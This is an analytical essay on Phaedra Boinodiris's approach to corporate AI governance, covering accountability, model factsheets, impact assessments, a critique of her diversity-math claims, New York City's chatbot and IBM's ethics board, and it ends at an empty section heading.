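# Phaedra Boinodiris on AI governance inside companies

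## Who Boinodiris is and why she puts culture before technology

Phaedra Boinodiris leads the responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting, which sells advice and project work to other organizations. Her IBM biography, *Phaedra Boinodiris*, lists her title as Global Leader for Trustworthy AI. She and Beth Rudden wrote the book *AI for the Rest of Us*. In *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later*, they recall arguing in the book that useful AI does not require enormous datasets and supercomputers. In 2025 Governor Josh Stein of North Carolina appointed her to his AI Leadership Council, which advises him and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training, according to the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council* page.

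Boinodiris works on AI governance, the rules, roles, processes and tools an organization uses to direct, check and correct its AI systems. Its aim is responsible AI, which means building, buying and using AI in line with stated ethical principles as well as the law. IBM also uses the term "trustworthy AI", which it defines by explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. Boinodiris's main claim is that companies fail at responsible AI chiefly because of their people and culture. In her view, nobody with authority and funding is accountable for the systems, and the staff who build or buy them do not know what to look for.

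### Why she thinks people are the hardest part

In an IBM article on governance, Boinodiris writes that an organization is not mature in AI, whatever its infrastructure and models, until it has done the work of earning people's trust. She calls earning trust a socio-technical problem, one that depends on people and institutions as well as technology. She divides the problem into people (the organizational culture), processes (the guidelines and practices of governance) and tools (the engineering frameworks), and says that people are the hardest part.

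She explained her reasons at more length on Pondering AI, a podcast hosted by Kimberly Nevala. She said that well over 70% of the effort of developing a model goes into choosing data, and that most of the questions this raises are not about programming. They include whether the data represents the people the model will affect, whether those people consented to its collection, and whether a specialist in the field would think it right for the problem. Universities have taught computing and the humanities in separate buildings, and in her view companies then hired along the same lines, so the engineers who build models often have no training in how a system can harm one group more than another. The culture she recommends combines humility, a willingness to learn, people from many disciplines and backgrounds, and psychological safety, which means that staff can object to a project without fearing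 for their jobs.

The 70% figure supports this argument less than she suggests. It measures effort, and a task can take most of the time without causing most of the failures. Much data work, such as cleaning, labelling and merging records, is also technical. A company that licenses a general-purpose model from a large developer chooses none of the training data. When buying and using the model, people at that company still have to decide whether it suits the task and who checks it. Boinodiris does cover purchasing, but the case for culture at such a company has to rest on something other than the labor of choosing data, and she rests it mostly on accountability.

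### "No one", "we don't use AI" and "everyone"

Boinodiris regularly asks large audiences who in their organization is accountable for responsible outcomes from AI. She reports in IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* that the most common answer is "no one", followed by "we don't use AI" and "everyone", and she rejects all three.

She treats "no one" as an inexcusable answer and spends little time arguing against it. If a model's output is unfair to customers and no person is accountable for it, nobody has a reason to look for the problem or the authority to fix it.

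Boinodiris thinks companies are almost always wrong when they say "We don't use AI." Software suppliers put AI into products that companies already license, and employees use AI tools whether or not anyone keeps track. She cited a forecast that 80% of software vendors would have AI in their enterprise applications by 2026. So a company that says this usually has no record of its AI and has not told its employees which uses of AI it allows.

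Boinodiris has more respect for the answer "everyone," which she calls noble. She agrees that everybody who works on a model, from its design to its retirement, bears some responsibility, but she objects that when everyone shares a duty, nobody in particular has to perform it. Her objection seems right, though it needs a distinction that she leaves implicit. A data engineer can answer for the quality of a dataset, and a purchasing manager for the terms of a contract, but neither can answer for the decision to deploy the system, because neither had the authority to make it.

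The three answers Boinodiris hears are weak evidence about companies in general and can't establish how common the problem is. She publishes no counts, and the people in the room chose to attend an AI event. An attendee who says "no one" may not know who holds the job. She also varies the wording of the question and the order of the answers. In the Infosys Knowledge Institute's interview podcast *AI Interrogator* (2024), she described asking who is accountable for *equitable* outcomes and listed "we don't use AI" first. The pattern is still plausible, and an employee not knowing who is accountable is also a governance failure.

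### The funded mandate

From these answers Boinodiris concludes that organizations need accountable leaders with a "funded mandate", meaning formal authority from senior leadership, a budget and staff. She told the Infosys interviewer, Kate Bevan, that those responsible must be able to audit models and shut projects down, and that most employees can do neither. They need funding because they have to keep a register of the organization's AI, audit it, follow new regulation and run training. She says in the IBM article that this work "can't just be a side gig".

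She is less definite about who should hold the job. She sometimes speaks of one person and sometimes of a person or team, and with Bevan she spoke of groups of individuals. She repeated a common worry that giving it to the chief technology officer, whose incentives favor deployment, would be "the fox watching the henhouse". She said companies increasingly give the job to chief information security officers, who may have the right habits of mind from working with privacy and security rules. But discrimination and bias are outside their traditional work, and she said of the arrangement, "We'll see." She also wants lawyers and communications specialists involved, as well as people who understand the models.

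A powerful governance office could slow everything down, and Boinodiris concedes that colleagues may at first see it as a hurdle. She replies that a well-funded office can approve datasets, methods and types of use in advance, so that teams know what they may build before they start. This is reasonable for routine projects, but it helps less with new kinds of systems, which are often the risky ones and have no approval yet.

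The funded mandate also complicates the claim that culture comes first. Budgets, reporting lines and the power to stop a project are part of an organization's structure, and a board can change them quickly without changing anyone's attitudes. Boinodiris puts both structure and culture under "people". Separating them makes her position easier to defend. Staff fill in forms carelessly if the culture isn't receptive, even when governance has authority, and managers can ignore objections from receptive staff if no one has the authority to enforce them. She comes close to saying this when she writes that governance leaders must win over their peers and often cannot do so without consistent support from the chief executive or the board.

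### "Lawful but awful", and two meanings of value alignment

Boinodiris thinks it is not enough for the accountable leader to make sure that the company obeys the law, because an AI system can be "lawful but awful", meaning that it breaks no law but conflicts with the organization's values. A story she told Bevan fits the phrase, although she did not apply it there. At an event for Girl Scouts, a girl from Nepal described asking an image generator for a painting of two children in her mountain village. The mountains came out beautifully, but the children had blond hair and blue eyes. It is hard to name a law that the picture breaks, but a company that promises to serve all its customers equally well would not want to sell the image generator that made it.

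Boinodiris uses fairness to show why going beyond the law is difficult. Everyone wants AI to be fair, but some people take that to mean equal treatment, others extra help for those who start behind, and others reward by merit. An organization must choose a meaning and teach it to the people who build and buy its models, so she expects governance leaders to end up running AI literacy programs.

Her standard is largely the organization's own ethics, so a company with poor values could meet it by building AI that reflects them. Boinodiris partly addresses this problem in the IBM governance article, where she says that systems should embody the values of the organization, its users and the people the systems affect. She does not say there whose values should take priority when these groups disagree, as a lender and a rejected applicant may well do about what makes a loan model fair.

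The same passage uses "value alignment" for the work of designers and developers who build those values into a system. In *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* the phrase means getting colleagues to recognize how important governance is, so that they invite the chief information security officer to meetings about AI investments, for example. A company can achieve the second kind of alignment without the first. Its executives may all agree that fairness matters while its hiring model still discriminates. On Pondering AI, Boinodiris combined the two meanings, defining value alignment as everybody's recognition that the models must reflect the organization's values. This definition still describes what people believe, so someone also has to check whether the models reflect those values.

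### Two levels of governance

Boinodiris assigns winning support and checking models to different levels of governance. Organizational governance covers strategy and planning. At this level, a company decides what relationship it wants its employees to have with AI, which principles its models must reflect, what those principles require in practice, and whether it has the staff, training and intake process to carry them out. She places business leaders, AI ethics boards, data and AI leaders, policy specialists, chief product officers and chief information security officers at this level.

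Automated model governance deals with the models themselves, in development, in operation and as a portfolio. It uses software to track where data comes from, which models are in use, what risks they carry and whether they behave as planned. It involves development teams, IT leaders, chief data and analytics officers, data science leaders and the machine-learning operations teams who keep models running.

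The second level depends on the first. Software can show that a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, but it cannot determine whether that difference is acceptable or who should act on it. This dependence is probably the best argument for Boinodiris's ordering, and it holds even if culture is no harder than technology. IBM sells consulting and training for the organization, and a software package called watsonx.governance for the models. The claim that people are the hardest part suits a consulting business, which is a reason to look for evidence from outside IBM, though it does not count against the logic.

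### Do diverse teams build more accurate models?

Boinodiris argues mostly from experience, but she appeals to mathematics on the value of diversity in AI. An IBM article on the subject opens with the claim that all predictive models are more accurate when they incorporate diverse human intelligence and experience, which it presents as an empirical fact rather than an opinion. GovTech's promotional summary, *The Importance of Diversity in AI Isn’t Opinion, it’s Math*, names Boinodiris as the article's writer. Boinodiris (2024) makes the same claim under her own name in *AI ethics and governance in 2025*, where she says "It's not about morality; it's about math" and recommends bringing linguists, philosophers, parents and young people into design teams.

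The mathematics is the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose that *n* people each predict a number whose true value is θ. Call the prediction of person *i* sᵢ, and the average of all the predictions *c*. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions, so it can never exceed that average error. The theorem always holds. The proof splits each person's error into the distance from their prediction to the crowd's average and the distance from that average to the truth. When the errors are squared and added up, the cross terms cancel.

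Boinodiris's gloss is that when diversity is large, "the error of the crowd is small". That does not follow. Take a true value of 100 and two groups of three people:

| Predictions | Crowd's average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110, 115 | 105 | 141.7 | 116.7 | 25 |
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |

The variance triples, but the crowd's error stays the same because the average individual error rises by as much as the variance does. More diversity reduces the crowd's error only if the average individual error rises by less than the variance. It can also increase the crowd's error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example in which the variance grows from 0.04 to 0.14 and the crowd's squared error becomes more than forty times larger. In a passage that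 Romaniega quotes, Scott Page, the social scientist most closely associated with the theorem, warns that picking the most diverse group makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals.

Boinodiris also cites Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In her summary, diverse groups of low-ability solvers can beat groups of high-ability ones. Hong and Page make the narrower claim that a team drawn at random from a diverse population of *intelligent* agents outperforms a team of the best individual performers.

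The agents are simple search procedures. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) replicated a version of the model in which 2,000 points lie on a loop, each with a random height from 1 to 100. An agent has three step sizes and moves forward by one of them whenever that takes it to a higher point. When none of its steps leads higher, the next agent continues from the same place, and the group stops when no agent can improve. Nine random agents reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best individuals, and the random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals tend to share step sizes, so they get stuck in the same places.

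Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both in 2014. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that no single agent always finds the best answer but that all of them together always do, and it allows unlimited copies of each agent. Fifty agents drawn at random from six types will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty from a pool of ten thousand drawn the same way will almost certainly be copies of the same one. The random group's win is therefore unsurprising and offers no guidance on hiring. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, in which two answers tie in value and no agent can get from either of them to the best one. She reproduced the simulation's result but found that groups with the greatest possible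 diversity did worse than typical random groups, and she attributed the original result to randomness.

The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study* prints Page's reply in full. He accepted that the published proof omitted the assumption that no two answers have equal value, but called such ties a technicality with zero probability when values are random. He said the theorem's conditions are strong because it describes a case in which the random group must always win, and that the random group often won in simulations under looser conditions. He also said a group's potential depends on both ability and diversity, which is a more modest claim than "diversity trumps ability".

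Grim and colleagues partly agree with each side. They confirm the simulation result, and they reject Thompson's point about randomness because some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones. But on a random landscape, they note, the "best" agents are merely lucky, because step sizes that work on one landscape are no use on the next. When they smoothed the landscapes so that neighboring points had similar heights, skill carried over from one problem to another, as real expertise does, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. Reijula and Kuorikoski reach a harsher conclusion in their replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*: diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models give no reliable evidence of when.

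Experiments with people do not settle the question either. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes an earlier study in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem. *The Diversity Gap*, a review article, finds that the measured effect of diversity on knowledge is often absent and sometimes positive or negative.

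Even if the record were more favorable, the theorem would not fully fit the teams Boinodiris has in mind. It is about averaging numbers, and a design team does not average its decisions about what problem to solve, which data to use and whether to build the system at all. Often there is no true value to compare these decisions with, especially when the question is what counts as fair. Boinodiris also wants team members to talk at length, though she mentions research suggesting that crowds are wiser when members do not know each other's predictions. The theorem does apply to software that averages the outputs of several models, but the relevant variance is among the models, and a varied staff can build very similar ones.

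The problem-solving model comes closer to her case, since its agents take over where others get stuck. Something similar may happen when a social worker sees a danger in a dataset that an engineer has missed. That is a good reason to put the social worker on the team, but it depends on the particular knowledge the person brings and doesn't support Boinodiris's statement that "the wider the variety, the better".

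## The practices she recommends and the failures she reports

A social worker who spots a danger in a dataset can help only if the company has a place to record it and someone who has to read the record. Most of the practices Boinodiris recommends produce such records or get people to take them seriously. For example, suppose a retailer licenses software that ranks applicants for store jobs, and its recruiters read only the applications the software shortlists.

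### One hiring tool, from purchase to monitoring

The retailer's first job is to enter the tool in its AI inventory, a register of every AI system it has built or bought. "You can't govern what you can't see," Boinodiris writes in her IBM article on accountability. The inventory should include AI that nobody has examined, but it often misses AI in bought software. The retailer may have licensed its recruitment system years ago as a plain database, and the supplier may then have added ranking in a routine update. Because the update wasn't a purchase, no purchasing officer would have asked about it. An inventory built only from purchase orders will miss the tool, so the company also has to ask suppliers and business units regularly about new features.

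Each system in the inventory needs a factsheet. Boinodiris lists the main fields, and the retailer might fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry for the hiring tool | Problem it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shortlist applicants for store jobs | A manager later using the scores to choose whom to lay off |
| Accountable person | Head of recruitment | A tool that nobody has the authority to withdraw |
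| Data sources | The supplier's records of past hires at other retailers | Training data from a different kind of job or workforce |
| Audited for | Gaps in shortlisting between groups; agreement with experienced recruiters | Unfair or useless rankings |
| Audit schedule | Before launch, every six months, after each supplier update | Changes that nobody announced |
| Audit results | Tool shortlists 47% of men and 38% of women; launch on hold | A known fault that nobody acted on |

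"Factsheet" is IBM's term for an idea its researchers developed at about the time that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the similar "model card" in 2019. Boinodiris treats the two as the same thing. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a literature review, reproduces the headings that Mitchell's group suggested, which include uses the model is not suited for and results for combinations of groups, such as older women. A supplier can complete most of a model card but can't name the person at the retailer who is accountable for the tool, so the buyer needs its own record.

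Before launch, the tool's owner also fills out an impact assessment form covering the tool's purpose, its training data, who is accountable and whether it might cause disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group than another. The form should reveal harms that depend on how the company uses the tool. For example, a ranking that only sets the order in which recruiters read applications does less damage than one that decides which applications they read at all.

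An audit then tests whether the tool behaves as intended. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe a lender that ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model and asked relationship managers to compare its recommendations with their own. Where they disagreed, the model's developers investigated whether the recommendation reflected a real pattern or quirks in the data. The retailer could do the same with 100 old applications. That would expose rankings that make no sense to recruiters, but it would miss any bias common to the recruiters and the model, so the audit also has to compare results across groups of applicants.

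A company needs the supplier's cooperation to audit a tool it has bought, and the time to secure that cooperation is before signing the contract. Boinodiris quotes the research firm Gartner's warning that most software and cloud contracts contain no explicit commitment to responsible AI and that some disclaim liability for what the AI produces. For the hiring tool, the retailer would want the right to test it, a description of its training data, notice before the model changes, and the right to cancel the contract if the tool fails an audit. Purchasing staff have to know to ask for these things. In the Center for Digital Government's *Generative AI at the Tipping Point*, an IBM-sponsored white paper from 2024, Boinodiris says that setting principles is very different from having to "teach those in procurement what to be looking for".

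Monitoring continues after launch because the mix of applicants and the software both change. It has to cover both the tool's output and what people do with it. At a global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, the main problem with a fraud-detection system was that alerts went to the wrong team, or sat unresolved because no group clearly owned the next step, rather than that its predictions were wrong. The bank fixed this by mapping the workflow and reassigning responsibility at each decision point.

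### Why careless forms get through

Boinodiris and her IBM colleagues report the most trouble with the impact assessment form. According to the IBM article on diversity, most model owners do not know how to evaluate the risks of their own use case, and a common response is to ask how a model could be unfair if it gathers no personally identifiable information. In spring 2024 IBM also published *AI governance is rapidly evolving*, an article for government agencies that shares much of its argument with her own writing. It reports the same response, along with one from an owner who saw no risk of disparate impact because "I have the best of intentions". Some people who wrote such responses said they had read the policy and understood the principles.

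The second answer confuses motive with effect. The first is more tempting, and the hiring tool shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the supplier removes names, addresses and sex from every application, but the model marks applicants down for a gap of more than a year in their employment. It shortlists 50% of applicants without a gap and 20% of those with one. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women have a gap, then

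men shortlisted: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%

women shortlisted: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

The model favors men even without data on applicants' sex. Removing the personal data also makes this bias harder to find, because the retailer can't compare men with women unless it knows or can estimate each applicant's sex.

Boinodiris says forms are also poor because many companies do not reward staff for filling them in thoughtfully. An IBM guide to scaling AI similarly observes that data scientists under time pressure often overlook documentation, especially where governance requirements are unclear. Training helps owners who don't understand a form's questions, but it does little for those who understand them and are rushing to meet a launch deadline.

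These consultants' reports are good evidence of how the process fails. A single owner who has read the policy and still writes that good intentions rule out disparate impact is enough to show that reading the policy does not guarantee understanding it. The reports can't show how often this happens, because IBM doesn't say how many forms its staff have read or what share were poor, and organizations that hire consultants to fix their governance probably have worse forms than most.

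An independent study, *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), supports part of Boinodiris's diagnosis. It drew on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. Organizations often struggled to anticipate all the relevant risks, and like Boinodiris, Berrick recommends better internal education about risk and finds a need for training and executive sponsorship. But many companies also had difficulty getting information from the developers of models they had bought, a cause of failure that has little to do with culture. Even a well-trained and conscientious owner will leave the data field blank if the supplier won't provide the information. The companies were largely members of the Forum or its contacts, so they probably take governance more seriously than average.

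Published model cards suggest that the information is often missing at the source. Several studies have examined cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They disagree widely on the numbers:

- *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), based on a manual inspection, found that 99% of cards lacked the required details on out-of-scope use and 96% lacked them on bias, risks and limitations.
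- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards and some safety evaluation in about 65%, though often only superficially.
- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of models' components and documentation. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of them, a safety-risk assessment in 9.76% and intended use in none.
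- *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in method. Popular models are likely to have better cards, and a passing mention counts in a keyword search but not on a strict checklist. The zero for intended use may well reflect how the software builds its lists, since some developers do write about it. Even the more favorable studies find that coverage of risks is patchy or thin, while *AI Transparency Atlas* found that more than 90% of cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Developers seem more willing to describe how a model works than to say where it should not be used, which the retailer most needs to know. Hiring software comes with a contract and a sales team, so its buyers may get better answers than people who download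 a free model.

A complete model card doesn't guarantee that the model performs well, either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance independent users got. Both findings are reasons for the retailer to run its own audit.

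One bank in Lanzolla and colleagues' article has a different safeguard against careless documents. Its analysts write a model card covering the training data, the thresholds at which a customer's result changes, and tests for bias. An independent model-risk unit reviews the card with help from credit and regulatory specialists, and internal audit checks that everyone followed the steps before the model goes live. The reviewers would presumably send back a card claiming that good intentions rule out bias. This process doesn't depend on every model owner having the right attitude, but it does need reviewers with the skill and authority to reject a card, so Boinodiris's funded mandate matters here too. It is also expensive, and a retailer may not have the regulatory reasons to pay for it that a bank has.

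### New York City's chatbot

IBM's article for government agencies uses New York City as its example of good principles poorly followed. The city published an AI action plan in October 2023 and formal AI principles in March 2024, including one that AI tools "should be tested before deployment". But its chatbot for business owners gave unlawful advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes past tests in which following the chatbot's answers would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The chatbot also could not give the correct minimum wage.

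The dates weaken the example somewhat. The city launched the chatbot in fall 2023, months before it formalized the principle about testing, so the launch could not have broken that principle. Officials' later conduct is more damning. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that the city still had the chatbot online days after the first news stories about its answers. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. Officials added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer.

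The chatbot stayed up for nearly two more years. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, and by February 4 the city had taken it down. According to The Markup, a member of his transition team had seen its reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Journalists audited the chatbot, and a new mayor looking for savings shut it down. This fits Boinodiris's view that somebody needs the authority to stop a project more closely than it fits IBM's contrast between principles and practice.

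Ordinary mismanagement also explains some of the failure. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a larger overhaul of the city's digital services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the office, after spending $100 million on MyCity, had managed the project and overseen its contracts poorly. An agency with that record might have launched a bad chatbot however well its staff understood AI ethics.

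The city's wider AI governance has improved slowly. The Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) counted 30 of the plan's 37 actions as begun or completed within a year. But the state comptroller's follow-up audit of August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented all three recommendations from 2023 and that its risk-assessment process was still in development as of April, according to Smart Cities Dive. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and carried out some risk assessments only voluntarily. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The city has also set aside six positions for a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability,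 which the law required it to create by June 2026, but as of September it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### Training, hackathons and incentives

Boinodiris's main remedy for bad forms is to have people practice on systems they know. In her IBM article on governance, she describes a three- to six-month program for IBM Consulting clients. It starts with AI literacy training for the people who will govern, build and buy AI. Teams from several disciplines work through use cases from their own organization. They ask how an investment fits the business strategy, what its risks are, and which requirements would reduce those risks. For the hiring tool, a functional requirement might be that it gives a reason for every ranking, and a nonfunctional requirement might be that its shortlisting rates for men and women stay within a set margin. The teams learn to write factsheets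 and interpret audits, and finish with documents to show their organization's new governing council.

Meanwhile, IBM's consultants map the client's existing arrangements, recommend staff and processes, and help set up a pilot of watsonx.governance. This introduces the client to IBM's governance software just after it has learned why it needs governance, though a company could run the same exercises without the software.

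For government agencies, Boinodiris (2024) suggests hackathons, short events at which teams compete to build prototypes. Months beforehand, a governance leader gives a talk on AI ethics. In the weeks before the event, teams attend workshops on their own projects. The body that sets the agency's AI policy acts as a judge, alongside specialists in the subject matter, diversity, regulation and cybersecurity. The judges look at the prototype, factsheets, audit reports and an analysis of each project's intended and unintended effects, so a team with a good prototype should still lose points for a careless factsheet.

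This gives people a reason to care about the documents, which ordinary training may not. But the teams work in unusually easy conditions. They have coaches and an audience, and because their prototypes have no customers yet, nobody finds out whether they predicted the right harms. The same owners may write worse factsheets six months later under a deadline. In its article for government agencies, IBM concedes that hackathons are not enough and that nobody can learn everything in three months.

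Boinodiris also wants companies to change what they reward. She argues that "you get more of the human behaviors that you measure" and asks which behaviors companies measure now, but she doesn't say which ones they should measure. The choice matters because counting completed forms encourages people to complete forms, not necessarily to identify real problems. It would be better to compare a sample of forms with later audit findings and credit owners who named the real problems in advance, including those whose warnings stopped a project.

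Boinodiris calls the practice "very useful" but reports no results for the people who went through it, so none of this shows that the training works. A fair test would have trained and untrained owners fill in the same form for a tool with known faults, then count how many faults each group named. In early 2024 there was little training to test, at least in American state and local government. Of the 17 officials the Center for Digital Government interviewed, about half were planning or developing staff training and only two had carried any out.

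*RiskRAG* (2025) comes closer to testing a remedy, though the remedy is a better document rather than better-trained people. In a preliminary study, participants who used AI at work rated a redesigned risk report and ordinary model cards on a five-point scale. The new report scored 4.46 against 3.40 for covering a wide range of risks, and 4.08 against 3.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them. Participants did not find it significantly easier to understand. These ratings are opinions, and they don't show whether the report leads to better decisions. Still, they suggest that part of the problem is the forms themselves, and redesigning a form costs less than retraining a workforce.

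### Can a form govern an AI agent?

The inventory and the form both assume that an owner can describe a system before launch. This is harder with AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools in pursuit of a goal. Finn interviewed Boinodiris about agents for IBM in *Agentic AI and what we should understand*. She likened agentic AI to several models strung together, with the output of one serving as the input of the next. She said that autonomy amplifies the existing risks and adds new ones, and that companies that leap to agents without basic governance face "an even bigger learning curve". She wants agents to be observable, so that people can track what they are doing. She also wants companies to put the foundations in place first, and said they can go fast after that.

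When Boinodiris was asked whether governance stifles innovation, she replied that 75% of AI investments fail and that a core reason is that people trust the AI too little or too much. She attributed the figure only to "many analysts", and a failure rate alone is not evidence of why the investments fail.

When models work in a chain, as she describes, keeping a separate factsheet for each one can make an unreliable system look reliable. If each of five models is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The retailer can deal with this by writing a factsheet for the chain and auditing the chain as a whole.

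An agent that picks its own route is harder to assess. Suppose the retailer replaces its ranking tool with an agent that looks for candidates, reads their public profiles, writes to them and books interviews. With ten tools and six steps, it could take a million routes (10⁶), and no owner can assess them all. The factsheet's field for data sources is also a problem, because the agent decides what to read while it runs. It might come across a candidate's pregnancy announcement, which nobody anticipated when filling in the form.

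Others have reached similar conclusions. *Good governance, designed for the wrong moment*, a practitioner's newsletter from Projects by IF, argues that most thinking about AI governance, including model cards, concentrates on what happens before deployment. Digital Watch's *UK urged to prepare for agentic AI in government* reports that IBM called for moving from governing individual models to overseeing whole systems. Lanzolla and colleagues would keep rules and pre-launch tests as a baseline, then add audits of outcomes for systems whose reasoning is opaque, and further controls where one system's errors can spread to others. They support this with case studies and argument, but do not measure whether companies that follow the scheme have fewer failures.

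Some companies already build later checks into their forms. MIT CISR (2026), a research center at MIT, describes a highly regulated organization that used simple intake forms to sort generative AI projects into three levels of risk. Teams with low-risk projects went ahead on their own with approved tools, while high-risk projects went to a full committee. The organization also required a periodic "look back" at projects it had already sorted. Periodic reviews would help with an agent whose job has gradually grown, but they are too slow for one that can write to a thousand candidates in an afternoon.

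The register and the form are still useful for agents if the owner uses them to set limits rather than to predict behavior. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) recommends defining an agent's capabilities according to the context in which it operates. For the hiring agent, the form could list the sites it may read, the messages it may send without approval and the decisions it must leave to a recruiter. Software permissions can enforce many of these limits. For the rest, someone must read the logs, and someone must be able to halt the agent while it is running. IBM's guide to scaling AI lists traceability and reproducibility among the challenges of agents, so the observability Boinodiris asks for may be difficult to achieve even in a company that has the foundations she recommends.

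## What IBM's own governance and company surveys show

IBM presents itself as a company that already has these foundations. In its article on diversity, IBM describes a "client zero" approach, in which it tries on itself the systems and practices it would recommend to clients. Boinodiris helps run this effort. According to an IBM biography, she is the AI ethics board's focal point for all of consulting and leads the company's Trustworthy AI Center of Excellence.

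The center trains staff at every level in AI ethics and invites anyone interested to join. In its applied courses, people from different countries and disciplines work on real projects and look for ways a model could harm one group more than another. Boinodiris recommends a similar practice to clients. IBM's article gives no more evidence than she does of how the practice affects the way people judge risk.

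### How a proposal reaches IBM's ethics board

If IBM's consultants wanted to build the retailer's hiring tool, they would first take the proposal to a focal point, IBM's name for a person in a business unit who is trained in AI ethics and screens proposed uses. According to IBM (2024), in *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board*, the assessment covers the data behind the technology, which clients or staff will use it and where, and whether someone could use it for a second, harmful purpose. The focal point handles ordinary risks and sends hard cases to the board. The review ends by setting guardrails, which for the hiring tool might include a ban on using its scores to choose whom to lay off.

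A Policy Advisory Committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps set how much risk the company will accept. IBM's outline of the framework also describes a network of employees who promote the principles within their teams, and a project office that helps prepare the board's agenda. IBM has focal points because of its size. Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* observes that a central board alone could not oversee such a large workforce.

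In 2021 the board had about 20 members, all department leaders. The members IBM named in 2024 came from privacy, research, public policy, sustainability, social responsibility, and leadership and culture. Another member ran product management for IBM's data and AI software, so the board included someone who knew the products well and had a stake in selling them.

IBM confirms that its AI Ethics Board is now called the Responsible Technology Board. According to the company's current description of its responsible technology program, the board's work also covers other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing. Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi chair the board. In 2024, Rossi co-chaired it with Christina Montgomery, then the chief privacy officer.

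### What IBM has published about results

Boinodiris wants governance leaders who can shut projects down, so the most useful record would be a list of projects that IBM's board had refused or changed. One refusal is public. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports that Montgomery told Reuters the board declined because manual checks would work and intrude less on privacy. IBM later dropped its face-recognition service.

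This shows that the board can turn down a paying client. It is weaker evidence that the board would do so at a high cost, since IBM soon left that business anyway. In the same Reuters story, Google's cloud unit gave up more when its ethics committee voted unanimously against a credit-scoring project in a market the unit expected to be worth billions of dollars a year.

IBM's five-year review of the board reports that more than 600 suppliers had received ethics training by the end of 2023, but it doesn't give the number of projects reviewed, changed or refused. IBM has published more detail about an unnamed financial company, where a team examined all 165 features of a credit-scoring model and removed three because they had no causal link to repayment. Outsiders would learn more from a few accounts like that from IBM's own board than they do from the organization chart.

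The one measured result is faster data clearance. Before IBM's developers can train a model on a dataset, the company checks where the data came from and what rights it has to use it. In early 2024 IBM began testing provenance standards, 22 fields describing a dataset's origin and rights, which it had created with 18 other companies in the Data & Trust Alliance. Over about eight months, the time to process a clearance request fell by an estimated 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own, according to IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*. IBM does not publish the actual times.

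The standards were not the only reason reviews got faster. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) calls them "a meaningful contributing factor" and acknowledges that IBM was also changing its technology and processes. Speed is also an incomplete measure, because reviewers can work faster by checking less. IBM mentions early signs of better data quality but gives no figure.

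The result supports Boinodiris's claim that governance doesn't have to slow a company down, but it offers little support for putting culture first. The gains seem to have come from common fields, better software and a simpler process. When IBM's developers and researchers had trouble applying the standards, it was generally because the standards and guidance were unclear, not because they lacked knowledge, and IBM suggested changes to the standards and guidance.

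### IBM's retreat on diversity

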